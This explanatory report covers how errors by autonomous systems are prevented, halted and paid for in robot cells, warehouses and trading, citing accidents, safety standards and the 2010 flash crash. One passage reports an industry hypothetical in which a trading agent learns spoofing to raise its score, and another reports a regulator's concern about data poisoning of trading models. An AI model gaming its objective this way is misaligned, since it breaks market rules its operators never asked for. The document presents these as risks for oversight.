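# How errors by autonomous systems in factories, logistics and financial markets are stopped, reported and paid for

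## What counts as an error, and the ways to contain one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Factories, warehouses and financial markets have used such systems for decades, and engineers, exchanges, regulators and courts have developed ways to limit the damage from their errors. These include fences, stop buttons, order-size limits, duties to report accidents, and rules on who pays for them. Most of these measures were designed for systems that follow fixed rules, but they now also apply to systems whose behaviour comes from training data, including a few that run on language models.

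In a car plant's welding cell, a robot arm moves through a stored sequence of positions to weld each car body, and a fence keeps people out of its reach. Car makers, the largest users of industrial robots in the United States, installed 13,500 of the country's 38,000 new units in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

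In a large warehouse, hundreds of low, flat robots drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to the people who pack orders. Each trip is easy on its own, but the traffic is hard to manage because every robot's route depends on where the others are.

In the financial case, the autonomous system is software. A fund wants to buy a million shares without pushing up the price, so a program splits the purchase into thousands of small orders and sends them to an exchange through the day. The trader sets the total and the deadline but does not approve the individual orders.

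In factories, logistics and financial markets, an error is an action by an autonomous system that the people running it did not intend and that causes or could cause harm. A trading program that makes a sensible bet and loses has not malfunctioned. Some injuries also happen without a machine error. *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran that associated robotic Amazon warehouses with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than conventional sites. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. If a worker strains a shoulder keeping up with robots that are running as planned, no machine error has occurred, and a stop button would not have prevented the injury.

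### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Fixed-rule automation follows its program, and an engineer can read the rule that produced any movement or order. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so the only way to find out how it responds to an unfamiliar input is to test it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand, which makes it much harder to list everything that could go wrong.

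Factories mostly use fixed rules. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counts 5 million industrial robots in operation and more than 600,000 installed during 2025. Those totals are not broken down by software, so "mostly" is an inference from the repetitive work such robots ordinarily do and from the federation's list of coming trends, which describes learned behaviour as changing the field. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, the federation warns that this kind of autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex.

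Warehouse automation is more mixed. The federation puts 2025 shipments of transport and logistics robots at 117,000, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots. When Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, with its fleet spread across more than 300 sites, it also introduced a learned model called DeepFleet to coordinate the robots' movements. The company claims a 10% improvement in travel time. In such a system, a learned model influences where robots go, while simpler machinery does the driving and lifting.

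Finance uses all three, though in different parts of the firm. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 75% of the finance firms it surveyed had adopted classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents. These figures somewhat overstate AI's role in finance. More than half of the firms using agents (29 of the 52 percentage points) were only running pilots, four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office work, and the sample included more financial technology start-ups (203), which adopt faster, than traditional institutions (149).

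Firms are more conservative about using AI in trading itself. Programs do much of the trading. About 63% of the hedge funds in a 2025 survey, described by Cocksedge in *Beyond the Data*, traded more than half of their value through algorithms, but such algorithms may be entirely rule-based. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members are market participants, interviewed practitioners for *AI in Trading* (2026) and found that learned models mostly work as components of larger rule-based systems. For example, a model forecasts a price or a volume, and conventional code then places the order. The FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading. The Dutch markets regulator AFM, in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), likewise says that machine learning is widespread in trading algorithms but fully autonomous agents are not. Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*,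 a speech for the Bank of England, agrees that trading firms keep autonomous AI mostly to lower-risk tasks such as research, but she cites the FMSB review for this, so her speech is not separate evidence. She adds that this could change quickly.

### Where errors come from

Some errors begin with a fault in the machine. A worn sensor gives the wrong position for a robot arm, or a bug makes a trading program treat a completed purchase as unfinished and buy again. A learned model can also produce bad output without any such fault, when the lighting or the price pattern differs from anything in its training data. The cause is then harder to find because, as FMSB acknowledges, it may be impossible to trace an advanced model's output back to particular inputs. FMSB proposes putting less effort into explaining the model and more into monitoring its output.

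A machine that works perfectly can still carry out a wrong instruction, as when an operator loads the program for last year's car body or a trader types an extra zero. Repairing the machine would not fix either error. An instruction may also be right for normal operation but wrong at a particular moment. OSHA's *Robotics*, a hazard page from the US workplace safety regulator, lists the case of a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned between the robot and a steel safety pole. An accident like that can happen without any fault in the robot, if it runs its normal program while a person is standing where the space is supposed to be empty.

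Data and goals partly determine what a learned model does, so a fault in either can cause an error. AFM worries that people could plant false material on forums and feeds that trading models read, which would distort the trades without anyone touching the model. FMSB gives a hypothetical example of a badly chosen goal, in which a firm trains an agent by trial and error to get its orders filled on the best terms. Although nobody at the firm asked for this, the agent learns to improve its score by placing large orders on the opposite side of the market and then cancelling them. Regulators call this spoofing and prohibit it.

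Errors are hardest to assign when several machines work correctly on their own but interact badly. Two warehouse robots, each programmed to give way, can face each other at a crossing and block the aisle. FMSB gives a market example in which two large dealers independently use self-adjusting agents to quote prices in corporate bonds. Both agents respond to the same signal by pulling back, trading thins out, and the price jumps. One agent may also treat a price movement that its own orders caused as new information, and trade more heavily in the same direction. Testing either agent alone might not reveal a problem.

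FMSB says the risks in this case, while high, are the same in kind as those of any highly automated strategy. That is fair, since programs without AI can also react to each other in this way. But it offers little reassurance, because a limit inside one firm still cannot account for what the other firm's program is doing. AFM and Breeden both conclude that supervisors must examine how models behave together as well as individually.

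AFM's example of such a loop is from April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up. The swing added trillions of dollars in market value and then erased them before the White House denied the rumour. People also read the post, so it is unclear how much of the buying came from programs. The episode does show two kinds of error occurring together, because the information was false and many participants, each reacting sensibly to it, made the movement larger.

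### From prevention to compensation

Containment has six stages. The same list fits all three settings, although the equipment differs completely.

| Stage | Welding cell | Warehouse fleet | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach | Robots drive in areas closed to staff | An automatic check rejects an oversized order |
| Detect | A switch registers an open gate | A sensor picks up an obstacle | An alert flags a position that is growing too fast |
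| Halt | The arm stops | One robot or a whole zone stops | A kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones |
| Recover | Staff free the part, inspect the arm and restart it | Staff clear the aisle and the software reroutes the other robots | Traders sell or hedge what the program bought |
| Record | Controller log and accident report | Movement log and accident report | Time-stamped log of every order |
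| Compensate | Payment to an injured worker | Payment for injury or lost goods | The firm absorbs the loss or repays clients |

Trading relies on pre-trade controls to prevent errors. These automatically check an order before it reaches a trading venue. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gave national supervisors guidance on them in a 2026 briefing. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) summarises their purpose as keeping erroneous orders and malfunctioning systems from causing disorderly markets. FMSB stresses that caps on price, order size and total position sit outside the AI layer, between the model and the market. This independence matters more than how sophisticated the check is, because a crude cap on order size still works when the model goes wrong in a way nobody predicted, while a cap the model calculates could fail along with it.

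A cap can miss a pattern such as spoofing, in which every order may be within the limits and only the sequence reveals the problem. FMSB therefore also wants detective controls, which look for forbidden patterns in what the system has already done. These controls act later, so some harm occurs before anyone halts the program.

The last stages get less attention from engineers and cause more argument. The Cambridge survey found that 38% of regulators put primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of finance firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. A firm that expects to argue about fault after an error has a strong reason to keep good records.

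### What stopping achieves

Engineers call the condition a system enters after a fault, so that it does no further harm, its safe state. For a welding arm, this usually means standing still. A stopped arm blocks the production line, which costs money, but it cannot hit anyone.

Even on a factory floor, stopping a machine or cutting its power does not always make it safe. An arm holding a car door above head height must keep its grip and its brakes on when the power goes off, or the door falls. If the arm has pinned someone, stopping it prevents worse injury but leaves the person trapped until somebody moves the machine. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so it may topple onto someone nearby if its motors lose power. This was a laboratory problem until recently, but Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes humanoids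 as moving beyond prototypes.

A kill switch stops a trading program from placing new orders, but the firm still holds the positions the program has already taken, and prices keep moving. If the program has wrongly bought $50 million of shares and the price then falls by 1%, the firm loses $500,000 even though the program is off. Selling the shares in a hurry may push the price down further. A halt can also create exposure if it stops the program after only one of two trades meant to offset each other.

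In financial markets, a shutdown that protects one firm may harm others. A dealer that shuts down a faulty quoting program takes its bids and offers out of the market. This hardly matters if one dealer does it, but if several do it at once, buyers and sellers suddenly become scarce, as in FMSB's bond example. Stopping several welding arms together has no comparable effect.

### Seconds and milliseconds

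People can oversee an autonomous system in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action (so the system is not autonomous in the strict sense). With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. In either case, the person can serve as the first defence only if there is enough time for them to notice, decide and act, and for the machine to stop, before the harm occurs.

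Amazon's shelf-carrying robot Hercules weighs 145 kg, carries up to 567 kg and drives at 5.5 km/h, or about 1.5 metres per second, according to Dr. Web's *Amazon Robotics*. If, for illustration, a supervisor needs one second to see the danger and press a button, and the robot then needs half a metre to brake, it travels two metres before stopping. It would stop a metre short of someone three metres ahead, but would reach someone one metre ahead in about 0.65 seconds, before the supervisor had pressed the button. A person within reach of a welding arm may have even less time, which is why factories rely on fences and automatic stops and keep the emergency button as a backup.

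The calculation also assumes that the supervisor was looking at the right robot. A supervisor who looks at each of 500 robots for one second takes more than eight minutes to check them all.

In a financial market, a person has very little time to stop an error before it causes large losses. A faulty program might send 1,000 buy orders a second, each for $10,000 of shares. If every order goes through and a trader takes 30 seconds to read an alert, confirm that it is real and hit the kill switch, the firm will have bought $300 million of unwanted shares. An automatic cap of $5 million would have stopped the program after half a second. If the price then falls by 1%, the firm loses $3 million if it relied on the trader and $50,000 if it had the cap.

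Having a trader approve each order would not solve the problem, because checking those 30,000 orders at five seconds each would take almost 42 hours. Breeden calls it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent. Approving orders quickly also encourages automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. FMSB raises the same concern about sales traders who rely on AI-written summaries of their clients.

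People remain useful where errors build slowly, and in the later stages, when someone has to decide how to unwind a position or whether a robot is fit to restart. They also decide where approval is worth requiring. At Aberdeen Investments, orders have gone through without a trader touching them since 2023, but primarily for index-tracking funds and low-value trades, according to The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026), which covered a conference where the firm's head of investment execution spoke.

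## Fences, interlocks and emergency stops in factories, from 1979

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan was giving trouble, so the plant had Robert Williams, aged 25, fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack. Entering the rack did not cut power to the one-ton transfer vehicle, and its arm crushed him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a retelling on the electronics enthusiast site Hackaday. The plant had a tagging procedure for people who went in among the machines, but nobody had taught it to Williams.

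Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to repair a robotic arm. Unhooking the fence around the arm would have cut the power, but Urada climbed over it instead (why is unclear) and accidentally set the arm moving while it was in manual mode. His colleagues did not know the controls, or that opening the fence would switch the robot off, so they watched until somebody managed to shut it down.

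Williams's death showed that a written procedure protects only the people who know it, and that entering a machine's space should itself remove the danger. At Urada's plant, entry removed the danger only for someone who used the gate. Urada's death also showed that an emergency stop is of little use if the people nearby do not recognise it. Hackaday describes an American case from 1984, in which a 34-year-old operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had apparently thought that end was safe.

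All three men went in because something had interrupted normal work: an inventory fault, a repair or some scrap. A robot cell is fairly easy to protect during full production because there is usually nobody inside. Protecting people is harder when they have to go in for other work.

Engineers were already using interlocked fences before these deaths, and Urada's plant had one. The standards that followed specified them in much more detail. The first American standard for robot safety appeared in 1986, and the first edition of the international standard, ISO 10218, in 1992.

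### The layers around a robot

The outermost layer is the fence, which must enclose everything the robot can reach, including the sweep of its rear end and whatever it is carrying. The fence must be high enough and far enough away that nobody can reach the arm over the top or through the mesh. Designers also leave room between the arm's furthest reach and fixed objects such as posts, because the arm can crush a person against a post even if it would only knock them over in the open.

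People enter through a gate fitted with an interlock, a device that prevents the machine from running while the gate is open. Opening the gate triggers a protective stop, a halt that a sensor or interlock starts automatically. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, since someone may still be inside. A worker has to press a separate reset button, which should be outside the fence with a clear view of the cell. Where machinery takes a long time to slow down, the gate also has a lock that releases only after the movement stops.

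A gate gets in the way where someone loads a part every minute, so designers often leave an opening there and put a light curtain across it. The curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams that triggers a protective stop when anything breaks one. It leaves the worker's hands free, but it cannot block a part that flies out of the gripper. Once a person has walked through, the curtain no longer detects them, so the cell also needs either a second sensor inside or a reset that nobody can reach from there.

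The emergency stop is a red button on a yellow background that a person presses to halt a machine when there is danger. It stays pressed until someone releases it, and releasing it does not restart the machine. It works only if someone is there to press it, and Williams was alone in his rack. Fortune (2023), citing the technology outlet The Information and its two unnamed witnesses, describes a 2021 incident at Tesla's Texas factory in which a robot pinned an engineer against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm. A colleague hit the emergency stop, and the engineer was able to get out.

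None of these devices makes a machine safe to repair. A stop button or an open gate interrupts the control circuit, but the cabinet still has mains voltage in it, and a mistaken reset could restart the machine. For maintenance, factories therefore use lockout, which an OSHA standard has required in the United States since 1989. The worker shuts the machine down, opens the main disconnect switch, and fixes a personal padlock to it so that nobody can close it. The worker then releases any remaining energy, for example by venting compressed air or lowering a raised arm onto a support, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it has no power. If several people work on the machine, each adds a padlock to the switch and removes only their own.

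At Tesla, the engineer was working on three robots and had not realised that only two were off. Trying to start all three, the final step of lockout, would have exposed the mistake. Skipping lockout altogether can be fatal. In August 2024 a worker at Integrity Tool and Mold, an Ontario mould maker, died while repairing a computer-controlled cutting machine from the inside. The machine was neither powered off nor locked out. A court convicted the company in March 2026, and it must pay a fine of 185,000 Canadian dollars, according to The Safety Mag's *Integrity Tool and Mold fined $185,000 after fatal CNC machine incident*.

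Some jobs cannot be done under lockout because the worker has to see the machine move. On 29 March 2018 a 63-year-old American worker entered a cell of three robots to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart them so that the worker could see whether the problem was gone. After two normal cycles, the worker stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, whose probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* is based on a single OSHA document, which does not include the worker's reason for stepping forward.

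For this kind of work, robots have a manual mode that limits their speed and an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the hand-held control. The arm moves only while the person inside holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if they let go or clench, because a frightened person may do either. In the 2018 case, the operator, not the person in danger, was evidently controlling the robots.

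### Three ways to stop

The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop by whether and when the power to the motors is cut. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts to rest or is stopped by its mechanical brakes. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, but leaves the power on to hold it in position.

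Category 0 is the wrong choice when the motor is also the best brake, even though it looks the safest because it relies on the least equipment. A heavy spindle that would coast for twenty seconds might stop in two if its drive braked it. Cutting the power can also make a suction gripper drop its load. Two arms carrying one long panel need to slow down together, or they may twist or drop it. A single fast arm can leave its programmed path when its brakes clamp unevenly, and hit a fixture it would otherwise have missed.

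Category 1 relies on the drive electronics to bring the arm to rest, and those electronics may be what failed. Designers therefore add a timer that cuts the power after, for example, half a second, whether or not the arm has stopped. An emergency stop can be category 0 or category 1 but not category 2, because someone who presses the button needs to know that the motors will end up without power.

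Category 2 is useful for short interruptions. A worker can reach in to straighten a part while the arm holds still, and production continues a few seconds later with no restart procedure. Because the motors stay live while the worker is next to the arm, a separate circuit has to monitor the arm's position and cut the power if it moves.

### How reliable a stop has to be

Engineers call a part of the control system a safety function if its failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping the arm when someone opens a gate. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that the stop would not work when someone needed it.

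| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Average interval at that limit, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The designer chooses the level by judging how bad the injury would be, how often or for how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. An arm that can kill and moves too fast to dodge needs level d if people seldom enter its cell, and level e if they enter constantly.

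At the limit for level d, one function would fail dangerously about once every 114 years, so a car maker with 1,000 such functions could expect nearly nine dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because someone would also have to open the gate before anyone had noticed the failure. This is why the standard gives credit for self-testing as well as for durable components.

In a typical gate circuit that reaches level d, the gate switch has two separate contacts, each with its own wire to a safety controller. The controller operates two power switches in series, so that opening either of them removes power from the motors. If one contact sticks, the other still stops the robot. The controller also detects that the two signals differ and blocks a reset until someone repairs the fault, so the robot cannot keep running with one fault until a second occurs. The designer must also show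 that one event, such as a flooded cable duct, would not disable both channels.

These safeguards run separately from the program that moves the robot. The motion program is long, and the plant changes it whenever the product changes, so there is no realistic way to prove after every edit that it could never ignore an open gate. The safety controller does very little and seldom changes, so it can be tested thoroughly. FMSB argues for keeping order caps outside a trading model on the same principle. Because the safeguards are separate, a factory can also replace a fixed motion program with a learned one and keep its stop circuit, though it has to measure the stopping times again if the new movements are faster or the loads heavier.

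### Where to put a light curtain

However reliable it is, a protective stop fails if the person arrives before the arm has come to rest. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard, and its current edition, from 2024, puts the general formula as

S = K × T + D + Z

In this formula, which leaves out the standard's subscripts, S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from when the beam is broken until the machine stops. D allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it, and Z is any extra margin the installation needs.

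Suppose the curtain takes 0.02 seconds to react, the safety controller 0.03 and the arm 0.35 to stop, so that T is 0.4 seconds. At the standard's walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, the person covers 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 mm. If the curtain can detect an object 14 mm thick, roughly a finger, D is zero, and without any extra margin the curtain has to stand at least 640 mm from the nearest point the arm can reach.

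A cheaper curtain that detects only objects of 30 mm or more lets a hand reach further through before it is detected. For curtains of this type, D is eight times the amount by which the detectable size exceeds 14 mm. Here D is 8 × 16 = 128 mm, and the distance becomes 768 mm. For curtains closer than 500 mm, the standard uses a faster speed, 2,000 mm/s, because at short range a quick hand movement matters more than walking. The faster speed does not apply here, since even with it the distance is well above 500 mm.

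Stopping time is the number most likely to change after installation. If worn brakes raise the total to 0.5 seconds, the required distance grows to 928 mm. The curtain at 768 mm is then 160 mm too close, and a person walking in at the assumed speed reaches the arm a tenth of a second before it stops. Tests of the curtain alone would not detect this, so plants need to remeasure stopping time periodically and after any increase in speed or load. The formula also doesn't cover someone who runs or falls through the opening, because it assumes a brisk walking speed of 1,600 mm/s.

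### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO published a thorough revision of its robot standard in February 2025, replacing the 2011 version. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished cell, including its fences, grippers and conveyors. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* summarises the changes. Matthias Umbreit, who wrote it, helps run the German committee on robot safety.

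The 2011 edition required one reliability level, d, for nearly every safety function, along with a circuit that survives any single fault. An annex in the new Part 2 lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot cell and gives each its own default level. The protective stop, the enabling device and the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 mm/s, all get level d. The emergency stop gets only level c, which allows it to fail up to three times as often as the gate switch. This makes sense if the emergency stop is a backup for cases that the automatic devices miss. A designer may depart from the default level after a fuller risk assessment, which involves much more paperwork.

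Another addition is a safety function for the normal stop, which operators use, for example, at the end of a shift. The arm has to come to rest without, for instance, letting go of its load. Umbreit says this should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Operators who have no convenient ordinary stop tend to use the emergency stop instead, and if they do so every evening, people who hear the line go quiet may no longer take it as a sign of danger.

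Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class 1 covers very weak robots that clearly pose no significant hazard, and their control functions usually need only level b. Class 2 covers all other robots, the vast majority. The revision also incorporates the earlier guidance on robots that work without fences and adds to the provisions on restarting and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity belongs in a safety standard because someone who can change a safety controller's settings over a network can disable a stop without touching the machine.

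On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive. A product that follows them is now presumed to meet the directive's safety requirements, as far as the standards cover those requirements. Part 2 alone runs to more than 250 pages, and Umbreit doubts that this will make designers' work easier. The standards are mainly for companies that make robots and assemble cells, and what happens to a cell in the years afterwards depends mostly on the plant that uses it.

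### The death at Dundee

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died after an accident on 7 April 2025 at the car maker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. ClickOnDetroit's *Fatal accident at Stellantis Dundee Engine Plant claims life of worker* (2025), citing the county sheriff's office, put the time at just before 1:30 a.m. According to a short entry by MIOSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, a motorised arm pinned him to a conveyor during maintenance. The entry is an initial report, and MIOSHA had published no findings more than fifteen months later. In July 2026 a spokesperson said only that the "case remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026). The site is openly partisan and campaigns on the case.

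Nearly everything else comes from a lawsuit by Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams. The Detroit News obtained the court papers, and the Serbian newspaper Novosti retold its account in August 2026 in *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*. Adams was helping to refit the plant for a new four-cylinder engine and was working on a large industrial washer, which a robotic arm loaded and unloaded. Two colleagues took a break, leaving him alone, and one came back a few minutes later and found him trapped. According to a worker's statement, he was hunched over with his right hand on the conveyor and the robotic arm pinning his right shoulder. His colleagues called an electrician to raise the arm.

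The suit's central allegation is that someone used a special key to electronically bypass the washer's safety mechanism, which let Adams approach and work on the washer although the equipment around it, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. Adams's estate also alleges that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures. Adams's lawyer told the Detroit News that there was no evidence that Adams himself had used the key.

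According to the court documents, a worker had also reported, two days before the accident, that the same robotic system had moved while in a test mode. If that is accurate, the plant had a reason to treat the arm as unpredictable. The report does not establish that the same fault killed Adams, because an arm running normally could also have done so.

Fives Cinetic, which the suit names as the washer's supplier, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. *Corporate safety mantras fail*, on the car enthusiast site ClubAlfa, attributes a slightly different argument to "plant attorneys", who say that the death would not have occurred if nobody had purposely defeated the safety protocols. The two versions may describe the same court filing, but it is hard to tell who argued what without seeing it. ClubAlfa also writes that court filings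 "reveal" the bypass, which is too strong a word for one side's allegation. Stellantis's spokesperson said publicly that employee safety is "at the forefront of every decision we make".

Stellantis asked the court to dismiss the suit earlier in 2026, and the judge refused. The case can go on, although the country's law usually shields employers from such suits. The refusal does not establish that anyone used a bypass key.

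### Why people defeat interlocks

A common type of gate interlock has a switch on the frame and a shaped metal tongue on the gate. Closing the gate pushes the tongue into the switch. Anyone with a spare tongue can insert it while the gate is open, and the safety controller then receives a valid "gate closed" signal on both channels. The self-tests find no fault because every component is working. The circuit's performance level doesn't account for false inputs like this, because it describes only how often the circuit breaks down.

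Workers have alleged that bypassing was routine at Dundee. In May 2025 several told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that people unscrewed interlocks and left them engaged while the maintenance doors were open. One spoke of "crunch time" after delays in the refit. In August a worker whom the World Socialist Web Site (2025) calls Nick described a "cheater" key of the kind mentioned above and said that managers encouraged shortcuts to "push parts". Several workers claimed that management had handed out such keys with the union's approval. No regulator or court has confirmed any of this, and the outlet is hostile to both the company and the union, but the production pressure the workers describe is a common motive for bypassing.

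If a sensor jams ten times in a shift and the line takes four minutes to restart each time the gate is opened, the line loses forty minutes. Workers can avoid most of that delay by using a spare key to bypass the interlock. The time saved is visible on every shift, while an accident may never happen, and the person who saves the time may not be the one who gets hurt. A bypass left in place also removes the protection of the next worker, who may not know it is there. Lockout avoids this by giving each person a separate padlock, which is one more reason an interlock is no substitute for it.

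Some people defeat an interlock because they cannot do their job otherwise, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. A technician who needs to see why a gripper misses every tenth part cannot do so with the robot switched off, and perhaps not from behind a fence. Unless the designer has provided a safe way to watch from close up, the technician will probably do it unsafely.

Designers can make interlocks harder to bypass, and the standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, addresses this directly. The usual measures include mounting the switch where nobody can reach it with the gate open, fixing it with one-way screws, and using a coded tongue or tag so that a spare from another machine does not work. The control system can also check whether the signals are plausible. If the robot has run for a month without the system registering a gate opening, the interlock may have been bypassed and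 someone should check it. These measures do little if the plant itself issues the keys.

Removing the reason for the bypass looks more promising. The designer can put the sensor that always needs adjusting outside the fence, add a window or a camera, or divide a long line into zones so that opening one gate does not stop the whole line. A category 2 stop shortens the restart, and a manual mode with reduced speed and an enabling device lets the technician legitimately stand near a moving arm. Each of these measures costs money at the design stage, before anyone knows which sensor will jam.

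Zones create a danger of their own when the interlock on one machine doesn't also stop every other machine that can reach the same space. In the Adams suit, the bypass was allegedly on the washer, but the arm that killed him was part of the equipment around it. The Tesla engineer was also within reach of a robot that he wrongly believed was off. A list of which gate stops which machine is therefore as important as the quality of the switches, and it goes out of date whenever a plant rearranges a line, as Dundee was doing.

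Managers decide whether anyone may stop the line to fix such things. OSHA's recent settlement with Fuyao Glass America is meant to change that. OSHA investigated the company's Ohio plant in January 2026, after a worker lost a finger while changing a heating element in a furnace, and found hazards, including in machine guarding and lockout. According to Plant Services' *Fuyao Glass America to pay nearly $400K after OSHA investigation*, the company will pay $399,999 and hire 12 full-time safety professionals. Safety professionals with the authority to stop work must be on site during every shift. On paper, that gives the decision to people whose jobs do not depend on how many parts are produced. Outside experts will also audit the plant every year.

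A trapped-key system builds a similar principle into the machine. Turning off the power releases a key that opens the gate, and each person who goes in takes a personal key from the gate and keeps it while inside. The power cannot come back on until every key is back in its slot, even if a colleague at the panel believes the cell is empty. The system is slower to use than a simple gate switch, and a duplicate key defeats it.

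## Trading halts and cancelled trades across a market, from 2010

A factory can usually stop one robot cell and keep the rest of the plant running, but exchanges also need a way to stop everyone from trading, because the harmful orders may come from hundreds of firms reacting to each other. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in a security or across a whole market when prices move by a set amount. US exchanges introduced a market-wide breaker after the crash of October 1987, but they had no common rule for single shares until after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of them within 15 minutes.

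### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares. Investors were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

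The company gave the job to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A seller who makes up a small part of the trading normally has little effect on the price, but high volume does not always mean that there are many buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 40,000, it sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. Something similar happened that afternoon. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. The sell program worked correctly, but its instruction was wrong for that afternoon.

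By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because the price moves tripped their internal limits, and together these stops removed the buyers that the market needed.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the safeguard halts trading if a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, would move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a single reopening price. The E-mini steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

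The pause did not stop the sell program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the rest over the next few minutes, while the price was rising. If the pause helped, it was by giving buyers time to return.

The pause covered only futures, so many individual shares kept falling. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes. A dealer who had to quote prices at all times but did not want to trade could offer to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. Once the serious orders had gone, ordinary investors' orders were matched with these quotes.

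The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share whose price was moving fast. Slides that SEC and CFTC staff presented later that month show that it operated more often after 2 p.m. (SEC and CFTC, 2010). However, it applied only on the NYSE, so traders could send their orders elsewhere.

### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, and Waddell & Reed was selling more than 12 times that number. On this evidence, the crash could have happened without any misbehaviour by fast traders. The regulators' staff drew on an early version of the paper, so it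 doesn't independently support the official account.

Other researchers put more weight on the links between markets. When futures in Chicago become cheap, arbitrageurs normally buy them and sell a matching fund in New York, which connects a large seller in one market to buyers in both. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) shows that prices for the same security on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the plunge. Menkveld takes this as a sign that arbitrage had weakened, so the seller reached only buyers in its own market. He and Bart Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) also found that splitting trade among many venues helps explain the extreme price moves.

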